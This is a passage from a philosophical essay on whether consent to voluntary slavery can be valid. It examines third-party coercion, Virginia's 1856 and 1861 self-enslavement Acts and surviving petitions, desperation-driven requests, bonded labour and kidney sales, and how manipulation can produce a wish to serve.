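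The second part of Wertheimer's test excludes trivial threats. Millum (2013) gives the example "your money or I mock you" in *Consent Under Pressure*; hardly anyone has to give in to that threat. Slavery is so bad that only a very serious threat could make it the reasonable choice. An asker who agrees to lifelong slavery to escape his sister's teasing would therefore not count as coerced, but that doesn't make his consent sound. The examiner should reconsider whether he can reason about the decision, or look for something worse that his sister has threatened.

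Zimmerman rejects the moral baseline. He thinks coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, and that a test that starts from who has wronged whom cannot explain this. He borrows Daniel Lyons's example of a donor who has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and the demand may be just, but Zimmerman thinks the threat is still coercive.

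Zimmerman also argues that some offers are coercive. Suppose an employer on an island offers a destitute person a job that pays barely enough to live on, but also stops anyone from building a boat. The job is better than starvation, but Zimmerman would compare it with what the person could get if the employer stopped interfering, which is passage to the mainland. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the coercion may lie in blocking the boats and not in the offer of work. Either way, the examiner has to ask whether the prospective master is keeping the asker from something better.

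### When someone else makes the threat

Ruth did not threaten Daniel, and she may know nothing about his brother. It is therefore less clear whether his consent releases her from her duties than it would be if she had threatened him herself.

Millum argues that it doesn't. In one of his cases, a coercer tells a woman that he will beat her up unless she gives $500 to a third person, who innocently accepts the money and keeps it. Once she is safe, she asks for it back. Millum thinks the recipient should return it because her consent didn't make it his. By leaving her only one reasonable option, the coercer in effect made the decision for her, and valid consent requires the person with authority over a decision to make it herself. That reasoning doesn't depend on who receives the consent, so it also applies to Ruth.

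Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer disagree. In their example, a pimp threatens to beat a woman unless she earns $500 that evening, and she offers a client sex for $100. They think her consent is valid even if the client knows about the threat, because they do not think he is guilty of rape. Millum answers that a client who knows of the threat and has $100 to spend on sex could give her the money without having sex with her. If he insists on sex, he is using the pimp's threat to get something he has no right to.

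However, the recipient of invalid consent doesn't always have to refuse to act on it. Millum imagines a coercer who will beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist can't stop the beating, and she tells him she would rather he gave her the tattoo than did anything else. He may go ahead, although her consent is still invalid. Under Millum's rule, the recipient may act on coerced consent only if doing so is a reasonable joint decision, one the two would reach if each took the other's position as seriously as their own. In another case, a man who needs a bicycle to get to work may buy one from a woman whose coercer has told her to sell it for $100, because he can't afford to give her the money and let her keep the bicycle.

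Other philosophers think consent given under a third party's threat can be at least partly valid. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds that it is valid if the victim can choose among all the options the person receiving it has a duty to offer, and that person has not added any autonomy-reducing option he has a duty not to offer. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, gives the example of a man who hires a bodyguard because someone else is threatening him. The client's consent to pay the bodyguard is valid, though he would never have given it without the threat. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, argue that consent under a third party's threat is only partly valid.

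These disagreements matter less in Daniel's case than in the bicycle case. Ruth could call the police, hide him, or sign a false deed of ownership to show his brother. On Millum's view, she should do whichever of these Daniel prefers if that would not burden her much. Gerver's view would also count against her if she had a duty to offer them and offered only slavery. Enoch's bodyguard earns a fee by protecting his client, and Ruth might likewise earn some rent by sheltering Daniel, but it is hard to see how that could entitle her to own him. Even if only real enslavement would satisfy the brother, a reasonable joint decision would end it when the brother died or went to prison, just as the woman gets her $500 back once she is safe.

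Ruth may struggle to discover the threat. Coercers who expect disapproval tend to hide what they do, and Millum warns that asking questions can put the victim in more danger. He thinks that someone who blamelessly doesn't know about the coercion does no wrong by accepting the consent, but that anyone who suspects it has a duty to find out more. His example is a woman in rural Nigeria who tells researchers that her husband decides whether she joins their study. The researchers need to learn how this couple makes decisions, and whether she would want to take part if he had no say. Ruth could ask Daniel in private whether he would still want her to own him if his brother were dead.

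### The expulsion law in Virginia

Virginia's legislature set up a formal procedure for examining requests to be enslaved, and some of the petitions survive. Many were made under threat from an earlier Virginia law, the 1806 *An ACT to amend the several laws concerning slaves* (available in Encyclopedia Virginia). Anyone whose owner freed them after the law was passed would forfeit their freedom if they stayed in the state for more than twelve months. The overseers of the poor, local officials who ran poor relief, could then seize and sell them and use the money for the county's poor.

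For many people this meant choosing between freedom and their families. In 1823 Elvira Jones had just finished buying freedom for herself and her two children, and had bought a house on the edge of Richmond. The Roosevelt Institute for American Studies' *To Live and Die in the Land of their Nativity* describes her petition for permission to stay in it. A woman named Elly told the legislature in 1812 that her enslaved husband, Nelson, had refused the freedom promised to him because taking it would separate him from his family for ever. Moving was also difficult because Maryland, Delaware, Kentucky and Ohio responded to Virginia's law by trying to keep newly freed people out.

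From 1816 county courts could let people stay, and the Roosevelt Institute reports that they almost always did. But the amending law, *An Act to amend an Act, entitled, “An Act concerning the emancipation of Slaves”* (Encyclopedia Virginia), made this permission revocable, and a person who stayed more than twelve months after an order to leave could again face sale.

Officials also enforced the law unevenly. The historian Ted Maris-Wolf estimates that perhaps 20,000 free Black Virginians were living in the state illegally by 1860. In *Bonds of Freedom* (2013), he credits the ties they had built with their neighbours, which helped them avoid or delay prosecution. The threat was still real, because anyone who stayed illegally depended on their neighbours' continued goodwill and could end up on sale to a stranger if it failed. Monticello's *Living Free in Virginia* notes that the number of owners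 freeing slaves dropped to a trickle after 1806, even though the state didn't enforce the law methodically.

### The Acts of 1856 and 1861

On 18 February 1856 Virginia's legislature gave free Black residents another way to stay, by becoming slaves. *An ACT providing for the voluntary enslavement of the free negroes*, reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia, required the petitioner to name a master in a petition to the circuit court and sign it in front of at least two witnesses. The clerk posted a notice at the courthouse door for a month. At the next term the court examined the petitioner and the prospective master separately, along with anyone else it wished to hear. A lawyer for the state attended to see that the petitioner suffered no injustice.

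If the court found no fraud or collusion and "no good reason to the contrary", it could grant the petition. The master then paid half of the petitioner's value as a slave, as assessed by the court, into court and gave a bond, a financial guarantee that the slave would never become a cost to the public. From then on, the petitioner had the same status as someone born a slave.

The petitioner received none of the money, which went to the public treasury after the clerk took a commission. So the state made money from every petition its courts approved, and the master acquired a slave at half the estimated price. Having to pay that half in cash may still have deterred some masters.

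A second Act, of 28 March 1861, changed the rules for voluntary enslavement. The table compares the 1856 rules with those in Encyclopedia Virginia's *An ACT for the Voluntary Enslavement of Free Negroes*.

| Rule | 1856 | 1861 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 for women, 21 for men | None stated |
| Application | Written petition, signed before two witnesses | Appearance in court, after twelve months' residence in the county |
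| Public notice | One month at the courthouse door | None |
| Examination | Both parties separately, with the state's attorney present | The same |
| What the court had to find | No fraud or collusion, and no good reason to refuse | The same, and that the master was of good character and the applicant understood the proceedings and acted freely |
| Payment to the state | Half the petitioner's value | None |
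| Petitioner's debts | No provision | The master paid them |
| Children already born free | A woman's children stayed free | They served the master until 18 (girls) or 21 (boys), for a sum the court set |

The later Act improved the court's test by requiring a finding, which the earlier Act had not, that the petitioner's act was "free and voluntary". But it also removed the month in which a petitioner might reconsider or a neighbour might object. It let a master have the parent for nothing and the children's labour until they grew up, and he had to pay for that labour only at the end. A parent who wanted to keep the family together might have welcomed this rule, but it also gave masters another reason to encourage petitions.

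### The petitioners

*Liberty, Bondage, and the Pursuit of Happiness* (Maris-Wolf, 2011) reports that more than 110 people proposed to enslave themselves in Virginia between 1854 and 1864, some along with their children. A few applied before the 1856 Act, when self-enslavement required a special act of the legislature.

John Martin lived in Albemarle County, and his former owner had freed him in her will. The Library of Virginia's *A Guide to the Albemarle County (Va.) Petitions for Re-Enslavement, 1858-1864* (2025) reports that he had stayed beyond the twelve-month limit. In 1858 he told the court that he had an enslaved wife and two enslaved children whom he was "unable to purchase and unwilling to abandon". He asked to belong to James E. Huckstep, and the court agreed. Three of the other four petitioners in the collection succeeded, in 1863 and 1864. The papers give no decision for the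 fourth, Satchell Grayson, who also didn't want to leave his wife and children.

The Chapman brothers, Jeptha, Thaddeus and Timothy, asked twice to be enslaved. Isham Tatum of Madison County had provided in his will for them to go free, with ten dollars each, once the youngest turned 21, on Christmas Day 1857. According to the Library of Virginia, two weeks before that date his executor, Nathaniel Tatum, and another relative asked the legislature to let them sell the brothers for the benefit of the estate. The legislature refused. The brothers then petitioned to become Nathaniel Tatum's slaves because they were unwilling to leave Virginia.

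In March 1859 each brother submitted a new petition, saying that he might have signed an earlier one when he "did not understand matters as well as now" and that he would rather belong to Nathaniel S. Wayland. This time the request succeeded, and the 1860 census lists Wayland as the owner of three men of about the right ages. The brothers had evidently reconsidered who should own them, and a second examination can catch such a mistake. But the three petitions share their wording, so someone else may have drafted them. Choosing a different master also didn't remove the brothers' reason for seeking one.

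West (2020), in *Nominal Slavery, Free People of Colour and Enslavement Requests*, describes a petition that should have made any examiner suspicious. In 1861 Walker Fitch, a labourer of about 22 in Augusta County, declared himself "weary of freedom" and asked to become the slave of Michael Harman, who owned his wife and children. The whole petition is in Harman's handwriting. Harman may simply have wanted a strong young worker for nothing. West thinks Fitch could also have had his own reasons, because he already worked for Harman and as his slave could have spent every night with his family. No record of a decision survives.

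Harman resembles the employer on Zimmerman's island. He offered Fitch a life with his wife and children, but Fitch couldn't freely live with them because Harman owned them. West gives a similar case from Texas, where Mary Reynolds's father, a free man, tried to buy her mother from a Dr Kilpatrick. Kilpatrick refused. Like Harman, he didn't need to threaten the husband, who ended up working in Kilpatrick's fields like the slaves.

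West also gives one of the few sums on record, from Arkansas. In 1859 that state ordered every free Black person to leave by the start of 1860 or choose a master. Anyone who did neither risked prison and being hired out to the highest bidder. Historians estimate that about 700 free Black people lived in the state, and most of them fled. In 1860 a sheriff caught Robert Deam, 55, living there illegally. In open court Deam "selected" as his master Thomas Yell, whose household he had been living with ten years earlier. The court valued Deam at $250, and Yell paid the county half, or $125.

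### What the historians dispute

Maris-Wolf disagrees with the many historians who have read the 1856 Act as a step towards enslaving Virginia's whole free Black population. He thinks they have misread both the lawmakers' intentions and how people used the law. He says the petitioners used it to avoid expulsion and keep their families together, and that legal enslavement with some domestic freedom could seem better to them than legal freedom in exile. He argues that the safeguards prevented the state and individual slaveholders from coercing anyone into servitude, and that the state, if it played any part, tried to prevent self-enslavement.

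The small number of petitions supports his account of how the law worked, but it is weaker evidence about what legislators wanted, since they may have hoped for more. West found just 143 enslavement petitions across the South, which had about a quarter of a million free Black residents in 1860. Yet she concludes that the Southern states were moving towards enslaving these residents in the longer term. By her count, seven states passed laws for "voluntary" enslavement between 1856 and the Civil War, and several others debated expulsion. Virginia's decision in 1861 to drop the price and the public notice also fits the older reading better than the 1856 Act does, although the requirement that the applicant act freely counts against that reading.

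West largely agrees with Maris-Wolf about why people petitioned. She finds that most wanted to stay with their families and in their homes, and she treats their requests as practical decisions by people in desperate situations. According to the publisher's summary of *Family Bonds* (Maris-Wolf, 2015), state legislation forced free African Americans to make "a terrible choice". If so, Maris-Wolf's claim that the safeguards prevented coercion can be true only of coercion through the 1856 Act itself. No court could use that Act to enslave someone who hadn't applied, but the 1806 law had already threatened many of those who did.

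### What the court could find out

The procedure was reasonably good at exposing private wrongdoing. Witnesses made it harder to forge a signature. A month's notice gave a neighbour time to report threats by the prospective master, and a separate examination let the petitioner report them out of the master's hearing. If a court had questioned Fitch alone, it could have asked whether "weary of freedom" was his phrase or Harman's.

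The court could see the effect of the expulsion law in what petitioners said. The Chapmans wrote that they were unwilling to leave Virginia "as the law compels them to do", and Martin explained that he couldn't abandon his family. But the Act directed the court to look for fraud and collusion between petitioner and master, while the pressure came from the 1806 law, which the state had passed. The state also employed the lawyer who was there to protect the petitioner.

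Whether the state's proposal looks like a threat depends on the baseline. By 1856 the expulsion law was fifty years old, so a newly freed person could expect either to leave or to stay and risk sale. Compared with that, the new Act only added an option, much as Nozick's slave owner adds the option of escaping a beating. But the Chapmans were morally entitled to live as free men in their own county, and measured against that, the state used the two laws together to threaten them with exile or sale if they refused to become slaves.

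The accounts that disagree about the drug supplier would all find the state's offer coercive. Nozick would use the baseline the Chapmans preferred. Zimmerman would point out that the state offering them slavery at home was also preventing them from living there in freedom. Wertheimer's test gives the same result for anyone who, like Martin, would have had to abandon his family to stay free, as long as "rights" means moral rights. Virginia law gave him no right to remain, so a judge who counted only legal rights would have found no threat and could have found such an application "free and voluntary" under the 1861 Act.

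The masters received consent that the state had coerced, so Millum's rule applies to them. Before accepting Martin, Huckstep should have considered what else he could do for him. White residents often signed petitions asking a court to let a free person stay, and Huckstep could have offered to sign one and pay Martin wages. If that failed, he could have become Martin's owner on paper and treated him as free. But the Act forbade collusion without defining it, and a court might well have counted this arrangement as collusion. Huckstep could also have died in debt, and his creditors could then have claimed Martin as property.

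Refusing the petition would not have protected Martin either. The court had a general power to refuse, but if it had done only that, he would still have been living in the county illegally and liable to sale, with no say in who bought him. He needed permission to stay as a free man. The court could have tested whether his request was voluntary by offering to help him get that permission and then asking whether he still wanted a master.

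A modern examination could have the same gap. If Daniel were a foreigner whose residence permit depended on having an owner, an official from the immigration ministry could question him and Ruth separately for a week and truthfully report that neither she nor anyone in his family had threatened him.

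## Whether desperation is making the request

Suppose Daniel has a secure right to live in the country and nobody has threatened him. But he has lost his job, owes a bank £8,000, and can no longer afford the insulin that keeps his daughter alive. He offers to be Ruth's slave for life if she pays off the debt and buys the insulin.

A request driven by need caused by drought or illness calls for a different response from one driven by a threat. The police can arrest a violent brother, and once he is in prison Daniel has no reason to go on asking. But if Daniel is asking because his daughter needs insulin, and Ruth turns him away and does nothing else, his daughter still has none, and he may take the same request to someone crueller.

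### Choosing because nothing else is acceptable

In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that people are responsible for their choices only if those choices are voluntary. A choice is not voluntary if the person made it because they had no acceptable alternative. She judges acceptability by an objective standard of well-being, so a man who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still chooses it voluntarily. Going without food, water or shelter is unacceptable by any such standard.

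Two of her examples show how the test works. Colburn (2008) retells both in a paper also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody would stop her leaving, but she stays because she would die on the way, so she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city inside a fence that nobody can cross, but she stays because she likes it there, so she stays voluntarily. The test therefore depends on why someone chooses, and even a starving man's choice can be voluntary. Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that someone who would have made the same choice with good alternatives makes it voluntarily even without them.

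Whether a request is voluntary also depends on what the person believes. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe because a robber points an empty gun at her. She doesn't know it is empty, so she acts non-voluntarily. Daniel's request could fail the test in the same way if a nearby charity gives out insulin and he has never heard of it. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* (Henden and Bærøe, 2015) extends the point to what people believe about themselves. Someone who has tried many times to give up heroin may be sure that he can't, and may join a trial that supplies the drug because he sees nothing else left to try. Henden and Bærøe present this as a plausible reconstruction and have no direct evidence of how such people decide. An examiner should still ask Daniel whether he has stopped looking for work because there is none or because three employers have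 dismissed him.

Colburn also limits the kind of unacceptability that can make a choice non-voluntary. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning has no morally acceptable alternative to saving it, yet it would be strange to call the rescue non-voluntary. Colburn therefore counts an option as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the chooser or someone whose well-being the chooser treats as her own. Daniel's daughter is clearly such a person. Olsaretti accepts Colburn's point about beliefs but thinks the moral character of the options should also matter. They might disagree about whether a man acts voluntarily if he sells himself to buy medicine for strangers because he believes it is his duty.

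### The surgery objection

The best-known objection to this test concerns emergency medicine. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* (Wilkinson, 2015) describes a surgeon who tells a patient that he will die within 24 hours without an operation. The patient agrees because he has no acceptable alternative. If that invalidated his consent, surgeons could not get valid consent from the people who need them most.

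Some lawyers accept part of this result. LSU Law's *Voluntariness*, a guide to medical law, states that hardly any patient takes on the risks of life-saving care voluntarily. But Wilkinson is surely right that the patient's agreement permits the operation. He concludes that a lack of alternatives, by itself, does not invalidate consent.

The patient's consent, however, only permits the surgeon to operate on him once, for his own good. Suppose she will operate only if he also signs over the next thirty years of his labour. He would be right to sign, and she may operate, but it doesn't follow that she can hold him to the thirty years. Olsaretti's test is much more convincing on whether the surgeon can enforce the agreement than on whether she may operate, since Olsaretti uses it to decide when people must bear the consequences of their choices.

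Olsaretti makes a similar distinction in a debate that Bornschein describes. Gordon Barnes had imagined a traveller who meets someone lost in the desert and lets him follow her out. The lost man has no alternative, but the traveller does him no injustice. Olsaretti replied with a traveller who will lead the man out only if he signs a contract to work for her for ten years at subsistence wages. She thinks this traveller does commit an injustice, because the traveller set the terms he was forced to accept. Bornschein objects that the traveller did not get him lost, which is true, but she did choose the terms. Ruth is likewise not to blame for Daniel's debts. Daniel proposed the terms himself, but Ruth can refuse them and still buy the insulin.

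Bornschein makes the stronger objection that if courts refused to enforce any agreement someone made for lack of an acceptable alternative, very poor people could hardly make a binding agreement with anyone, including each other. They would find it harder to borrow, and so to escape poverty. This is a good reason not to apply the test to every loan and lease, but a weaker reason to enforce slavery contracts, since a court can refuse to enforce those and still enforce ordinary debts.

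Wilkinson offers a different way to separate the surgical patient from other desperate people. He thinks a lack of options can invalidate consent if other people wrongfully caused it, as when a third party makes a threat. Poverty may invalidate consent in the same way when a government knowingly withholds support it owes its citizens. Wilkinson admits that this may seem odd, because two people in identical trouble could differ in whether their consent counts. His view would also be hard to apply, because to judge Daniel's consent, the examiner would first have to decide whether the health ministry ought to have paid for the insulin.

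### People who sold themselves

Self-sale was common enough for lawmakers to write rules for it. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* (2024), a survey of the historical scholarship, reports that the earliest versions of the *Russkaia Pravda*, a collection of Russian laws first compiled in 1016, allowed self-sale as one of three routes into slavery. By the early modern period, most people in Russian bondage had contracts that ended after a fixed term or when the master died, and they kept certain rights. The sociologist Orlando Patterson called voluntary entry a major source of slaves in Russia, China and Japan, and recognised that poverty drove many people to it.

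The historian Alice Rio found that some people in early medieval Europe gave up their freedom as a means to some other end, without being desperate. In one district of south-western India in the early nineteenth century, some people bound themselves to lifelong service to pay for a wedding. Their masters could mortgage their services but could never sell them. Postponing a wedding probably doesn't bring anyone's well-being below Olsaretti's threshold, so she might have to call these choices voluntary. An examiner who assumed that hunger drove every such request would have misjudged some of these people.

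In modern India, bonded labourers take an advance and must then work for the lender. *Bonded Labor and Serfdom* (Genicot, 2001) cites a 1978 survey of ten Indian states, in which an estimated 63% of bonded labourers owned no land. About 55% of their loans went on food, clothes, medical treatment and other basic needs, and about a quarter went on weddings, funerals and birth celebrations.

The terms of bondage could look generous compared with the alternative. The anthropologist Jan Breman, quoted by Genicot, says that a bonded farm servant in south Gujarat received no wage but was entitled to credit. Neither side expected him to repay it, and in effect it gave him a secure supply of food. An 1825 letter described debt slaves in South India as more comfortable than free members of the same castes. Where governments banned bondage but didn't strictly enforce the ban, many freed labourers went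 back to their masters.

These reports are the best historical evidence that refusing a desperate person's request can hurt him. But they compare bonded labourers only with free people in the same villages, whose lives might have been better if bondage had not existed. They also contain little about what a master owed the people who agreed to serve him. The 2024 survey argues that since abolitionists made force part of the meaning of slavery in the eighteenth century, observers have tended to play down the exploitation of people who consented.

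### Profiting from someone's need

Ruth could save Daniel's daughter and still treat him unfairly. Wilkinson thinks an exploited person normally gets too little or suffers too much, and also gives defective consent. In his example, someone sells a £10,000 car for £3,000. The seller isn't exploited if he is rich and wants a quick sale, but he is if he sells because the buyer's brother threatened him.

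This definition has the awkward result that if nobody is to blame for Daniel's poverty, Ruth could buy his whole life for £8,000 and some insulin without exploiting him, because Wilkinson thinks bad luck alone does not spoil consent. Wilkinson could still call the bargain unfair, as he does when the only hospital in a town underpays a nurse. It seems simpler to say that Ruth exploits Daniel if she uses his need to get far more than a fair exchange would give her, even if the bargain leaves him better off.

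Most arguments for permitting exploitative bargains start from that benefit. Economists often hold that governments should not stop adults from making voluntary agreements that harm nobody else. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, calls this the principle of free contract and points out that applying it requires first deciding what "voluntary" means. But there is a case for permitting the sale even if Daniel's choice isn't voluntary, because forbidding it takes away what he regards as his best option and puts nothing in its place.

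Janet Radcliffe Richards, a philosopher whom Wilkinson discusses, illustrates this with the example of a kidnapping. A family agrees to pay a ransom, but the police stop them because their consent is invalid, and the kidnappers shoot the child. Rules about valid consent exist to protect the person consenting, but here the police would have used them to make the family worse off. She also rejects the idea that people who sell a kidney for money don't really want to. They may dislike losing the kidney but still prefer losing it and being able to pay their children's school fees to keeping it and having no money.

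Daniel could say the same about slavery and insulin, but his having a good reason to ask doesn't give Ruth a reason to accept. The kidnapping example also supports allowing such a bargain, but not enforcing it. Suppose the family promised to pay the ransom in monthly instalments and then got the child back. The police should have let them make the promise, but no court should make them keep it. Similarly, a state might let Daniel accept Ruth's money but refuse to return him to her if he leaves.

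Wilkinson uses the kidnapping argument to defend paid surrogacy. He thinks the case for banning it is weak because a ban would harm poor women who need the money, and because governments could improve pay and conditions instead. That remedy would not work for slavery. A surrogate's contract ends, and in principle she can keep her fee and complain about the clinic. If Daniel's owner can order him to hand over his wages and keep quiet, better contract terms will do little to help him.

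In *Voluntary Slavery and the Limits of the Market* (2009), the political philosopher Debra Satz examines bonded labour from the standpoint of libertarianism and of Paretian welfare economics, in which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A bargain between a hungry labourer and a landlord can satisfy both theories. Satz thinks that neither individual choice nor efficiency explains what is wrong with bonded labour, and she points to three other considerations: how a labour market affects workers' preferences and capacities, how it exploits the vulnerabilities of the poor, and the permanent binding of one person to another.

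The first would matter even under a kind master. A labourer who has followed orders for twenty years may have lost the habit of planning for himself, and so be less able to use his freedom if he regains it. The third distinguishes bondage from a badly paid job, because an underpaid worker can take a better offer when one appears. A defender of free contract could answer that a starving person may reasonably accept both disadvantages, but would have to assume that starvation would still be the alternative if nobody could sell himself.

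### How legal bondage can remove better options

Genicot, an economist, challenges that assumption. She models a village where labourers earn wages during the harvest half of the year and nothing during the other half, the lean season. They own no property and cannot save, so they need credit every year to eat until the harvest.

Labourers might get a loan from a lender or from the landlord. If a borrower doesn't repay, a lender has nothing to seize and can only refuse to lend to him again, as all the other lenders will too. The landlord has more power over his labourers, because anyone who takes his advance must work for him at the harvest, and he can deduct the debt from their pay.

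If the law forbids bondage and is enforced, a borrower who defaults faces hunger in every lean season for the rest of his life. He therefore repays, so lenders are willing to lend. If bondage is legal, he can default, keep his whole harvest wage, and turn to the landlord once he has lost his credit. Lenders expect this and refuse to lend to him in the first place. The landlord only has to make his offer good enough for default to be tempting. Labourers then freely choose bondage because living without credit would be worse, even though they would have credit if bondage were unavailable.

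One of Genicot's examples uses hypothetical numbers in arbitrary units. The harvest wage is 2, lenders charge 11%, and a labourer values a benefit next season at nine-tenths of the same benefit now.

| | Bondage legal | Bondage banned and the ban enforced |
|---|---|---|
| What a defaulter can fall back on | 0.88 a season from the landlord | Nothing in the lean season |
| Whether lenders will lend | No | Yes |
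| What the labourer consumes in the lean season | 0.88 | About 0.95, all borrowed |
| What he consumes at the harvest | 0.88 | About 0.95, after repaying about 1.05 |

The loan would make the labourer better off than bondage. But if he got it while bondage was legal, he would do better still by keeping all 2 units at the next harvest instead of repaying, and then living on 0.88 a season. The lender would lose his money, so he doesn't make the loan. The landlord could afford to give each labourer up to about 0.95 a season, but he doesn't need to.

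The result depends on several conditions:

- **Harvest wages are high enough.** If they are very low, nobody will lend to labourers even after a ban. Bondage then spreads a small income over the year without making labourers worse off, and banning it gains them nothing.
- **The authorities enforce the ban.** Otherwise the landlord remains available to defaulters.
- **Lenders charge moderate rates.** Competition between them could ensure this, or they could limit the rates themselves.
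- **The landlord can commit himself in advance.** If he can't, he will give a defaulter only the bare minimum. Default is then unattractive, lenders lend, and the landlord has to compete with them, so legal bondage does labourers no harm and may help them.

The last condition has an exception, because a landlord who cannot commit himself might still bribe borrowers to default. If lenders know that he could profit from doing this, they won't lend. He then gets his labourers on the worst terms they would accept, without having to pay any bribes.

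An earlier model by T. N. Srinivasan gave the opposite result, that a ban would make bonded labourers worse off. He assumed that the landlord would turn away anyone who had defaulted on a loan. Genicot sees no reason why a landlord would refuse a willing worker for defaulting, and her assumption seems more realistic. But neither model shows what a particular ban would do, and officials would first need to know about wages and credit in the district.

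In 2011 the United Arab Emirates let migrant workers whose contracts had expired move to a new employer without the old one's permission. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, quoted in Blattman's *What happens when you release people from bonded labor in the Emirates?*, found that workers already in the country earned more after the reform. However, their analysis suggests that employers wanted fewer new migrants and paid them less. The change was much smaller than a ban on bondage, but it shows that people already in a restrictive arrangement and people hoping to enter one can have opposite interests.

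Genicot's argument is also little help to Daniel. A ban may bring lenders to his town next year, but his daughter needs insulin now. An official who refuses his request for the sake of future borrowers should therefore help him too.

### What happened to people who sold a kidney

Researchers can rarely ask slaves whether the bargain was worth it, but they can ask people who sold a kidney, which is also an irreversible sale that many make because of debt. *Ending the organ trade*, an ethical study from 2025, draws on surveys and interviews with former sellers, including a 2002 study of sellers in Chennai by Goyal and colleagues. Sellers seldom receive the full sum promised, and they often report worse health and no financial improvement.

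*Why do people sell their kidneys?*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that sellers in India and Pakistan hoped to escape debt, but none of them achieved financial freedom. They fell further into debt, and poor health made it harder for them to earn.

Bad information makes this worse. *The broker also told me that I will not have problems*, a study of the village of Hokse in Nepal, found that brokers were central to persuading people to sell a kidney. The villagers were poor and had little work, and the unexpected money attracted them enough to overlook the risks to their health.

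Interviews with sellers cannot show how they would have fared if they had kept their kidneys, since people with heavy debts might have become poorer anyway. Some of the harm also comes from brokers who cheat, and a well-run legal market might prevent that. So the studies do not prove that a desperate person can never gain from an irreversible sale, but they give an examiner good reason to doubt Daniel if he says one payment will end his troubles.

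In some ways Daniel's position would be worse than a kidney seller's. A seller goes home after the operation and can look for work, warn the neighbours or complain about the broker. Daniel would have no earnings of his own, so he would depend on Ruth to keep buying his insulin. But a master who keeps her word might feed him for life, which nobody does for a kidney seller. The most useful lesson from the comparison is that selling something irreplaceable may only delay the next debt if the cause of the first remains.

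### The relief test

Olsaretti's test depends on why Daniel is asking, and he may not be sure himself. The examiner can find out by arranging for someone to meet Daniel's need without conditions, then seeing whether Daniel still wants to be a slave.

1. List what he needs and what he believes will happen if he doesn't get it. Correct any mistakes, such as a belief that no charity supplies insulin.
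2. Provide the insulin and clear the debt, or get the bank to suspend it. Tell him in writing that he owes nothing in return and will keep the help whatever he decides.
3. Make the help last. Genicot's labourers have food at the harvest but know that the lean season is coming, and a week's insulin would leave Daniel in much the same position.
4. Let some months pass, and then wait for him to raise the subject.

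Ideally, someone other than Ruth would pay, because Daniel might feel he ought to become her slave in return. If nobody else will, she can give the money through a charity without telling him. She may not owe him £8,000, but she was willing to spend it when she thought she would get a slave. If she cannot spare it as a gift, she can lend it to him or offer him a job he can leave. Either would give him an alternative to slavery, although a loan would make the test less reliable.

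Some people might ask to be slaves only to get their debts paid. An official can avoid encouraging this by giving the same help to anyone in equal need, whether or not they have made such a request.

In a famine, the examiner may have no food to give Daniel. She can then only ask what he would do if he had enough to eat, and a hungry man's answer is weak evidence. She should assume that he is asking because he is hungry, and look for the least drastic arrangement that would keep him alive. A household that can feed a slave can instead feed a hired worker, who can leave when the rains come.

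If Daniel drops the request once his daughter is safe, Ruth can conclude that desperation was behind it, and he loses nothing by being refused. If he still asks after a year, with the debt gone and the insulin supplied, need no longer explains the request, and the examiner has to find out where the wish came from.

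## Whether someone else produced the wish to serve

Suppose a year has passed. Daniel owes nobody anything, his daughter has her insulin, and he still wants to be Ruth's slave. He tells the examiner that he ruins whatever he decides and that Ruth saw this long before he did. Ruth has been telling him so for three years. She hasn't threatened him and he no longer needs her money, so he passes the checks for force and desperation. But Ruth may have produced his wish to be her slave.

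### How manipulation differs from force and persuasion

Ruth could have influenced Daniel in several ways. If she threatens to have his dog put down unless he serves her, she changes his options. If she shows him ten years of bank statements and argues that he would be better off letting someone else run his life, she gives him reasons he can check and reject. If she hides letters from his bank, lets him miss the payments and then comforts him for being hopeless with money, she manipulates him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Joseph Raz's claim that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

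Philosophers disagree about what all manipulation has in common. On one account, it bypasses the target's reason, as hypnosis would. Taken literally, this leaves out most everyday manipulation, because the target usually thinks about what to do. Daniel thought hard about the missed payments. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum offer a looser version, on which manipulation is hidden influence that the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. That fits the letters but not nagging or guilt trips, which people often recognise even as they give in. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include too much, such as dressing up for a job interview.

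Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Besides producing false beliefs, as a liar does, a manipulator may produce undeserved guilt or fix someone's attention on a trivial risk. By hiding the letters, Ruth gave Daniel a false belief about his competence and made him feel undeserved shame. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account as the most influential, but rejects it.

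Ruth might influence Daniel without deceiving him. Suppose she sulks for a week whenever he makes plans without her, until he stops making them. Some philosophers count pressure as manipulation even when it involves no deception and falls short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. An examiner who looked only for coercion would miss this kind of pressure, although over several years it could change what Daniel wants.

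Noggle now thinks that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, since someone who gives in to pressure acts against his own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation can cover every case. Anne Barnhill's advice, which is more useful to an examiner, is to identify the feature of the influence that looks wrong and then ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. The examiner doesn't need a theory of manipulation to see that Ruth's hidden letters gave Daniel false evidence about himself.

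Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, although they disagree about which influences are manipulative. The reason is that Ruth has in effect made a decision that was Daniel's to make. Millum gives a similar reason for discounting consent given under threat.

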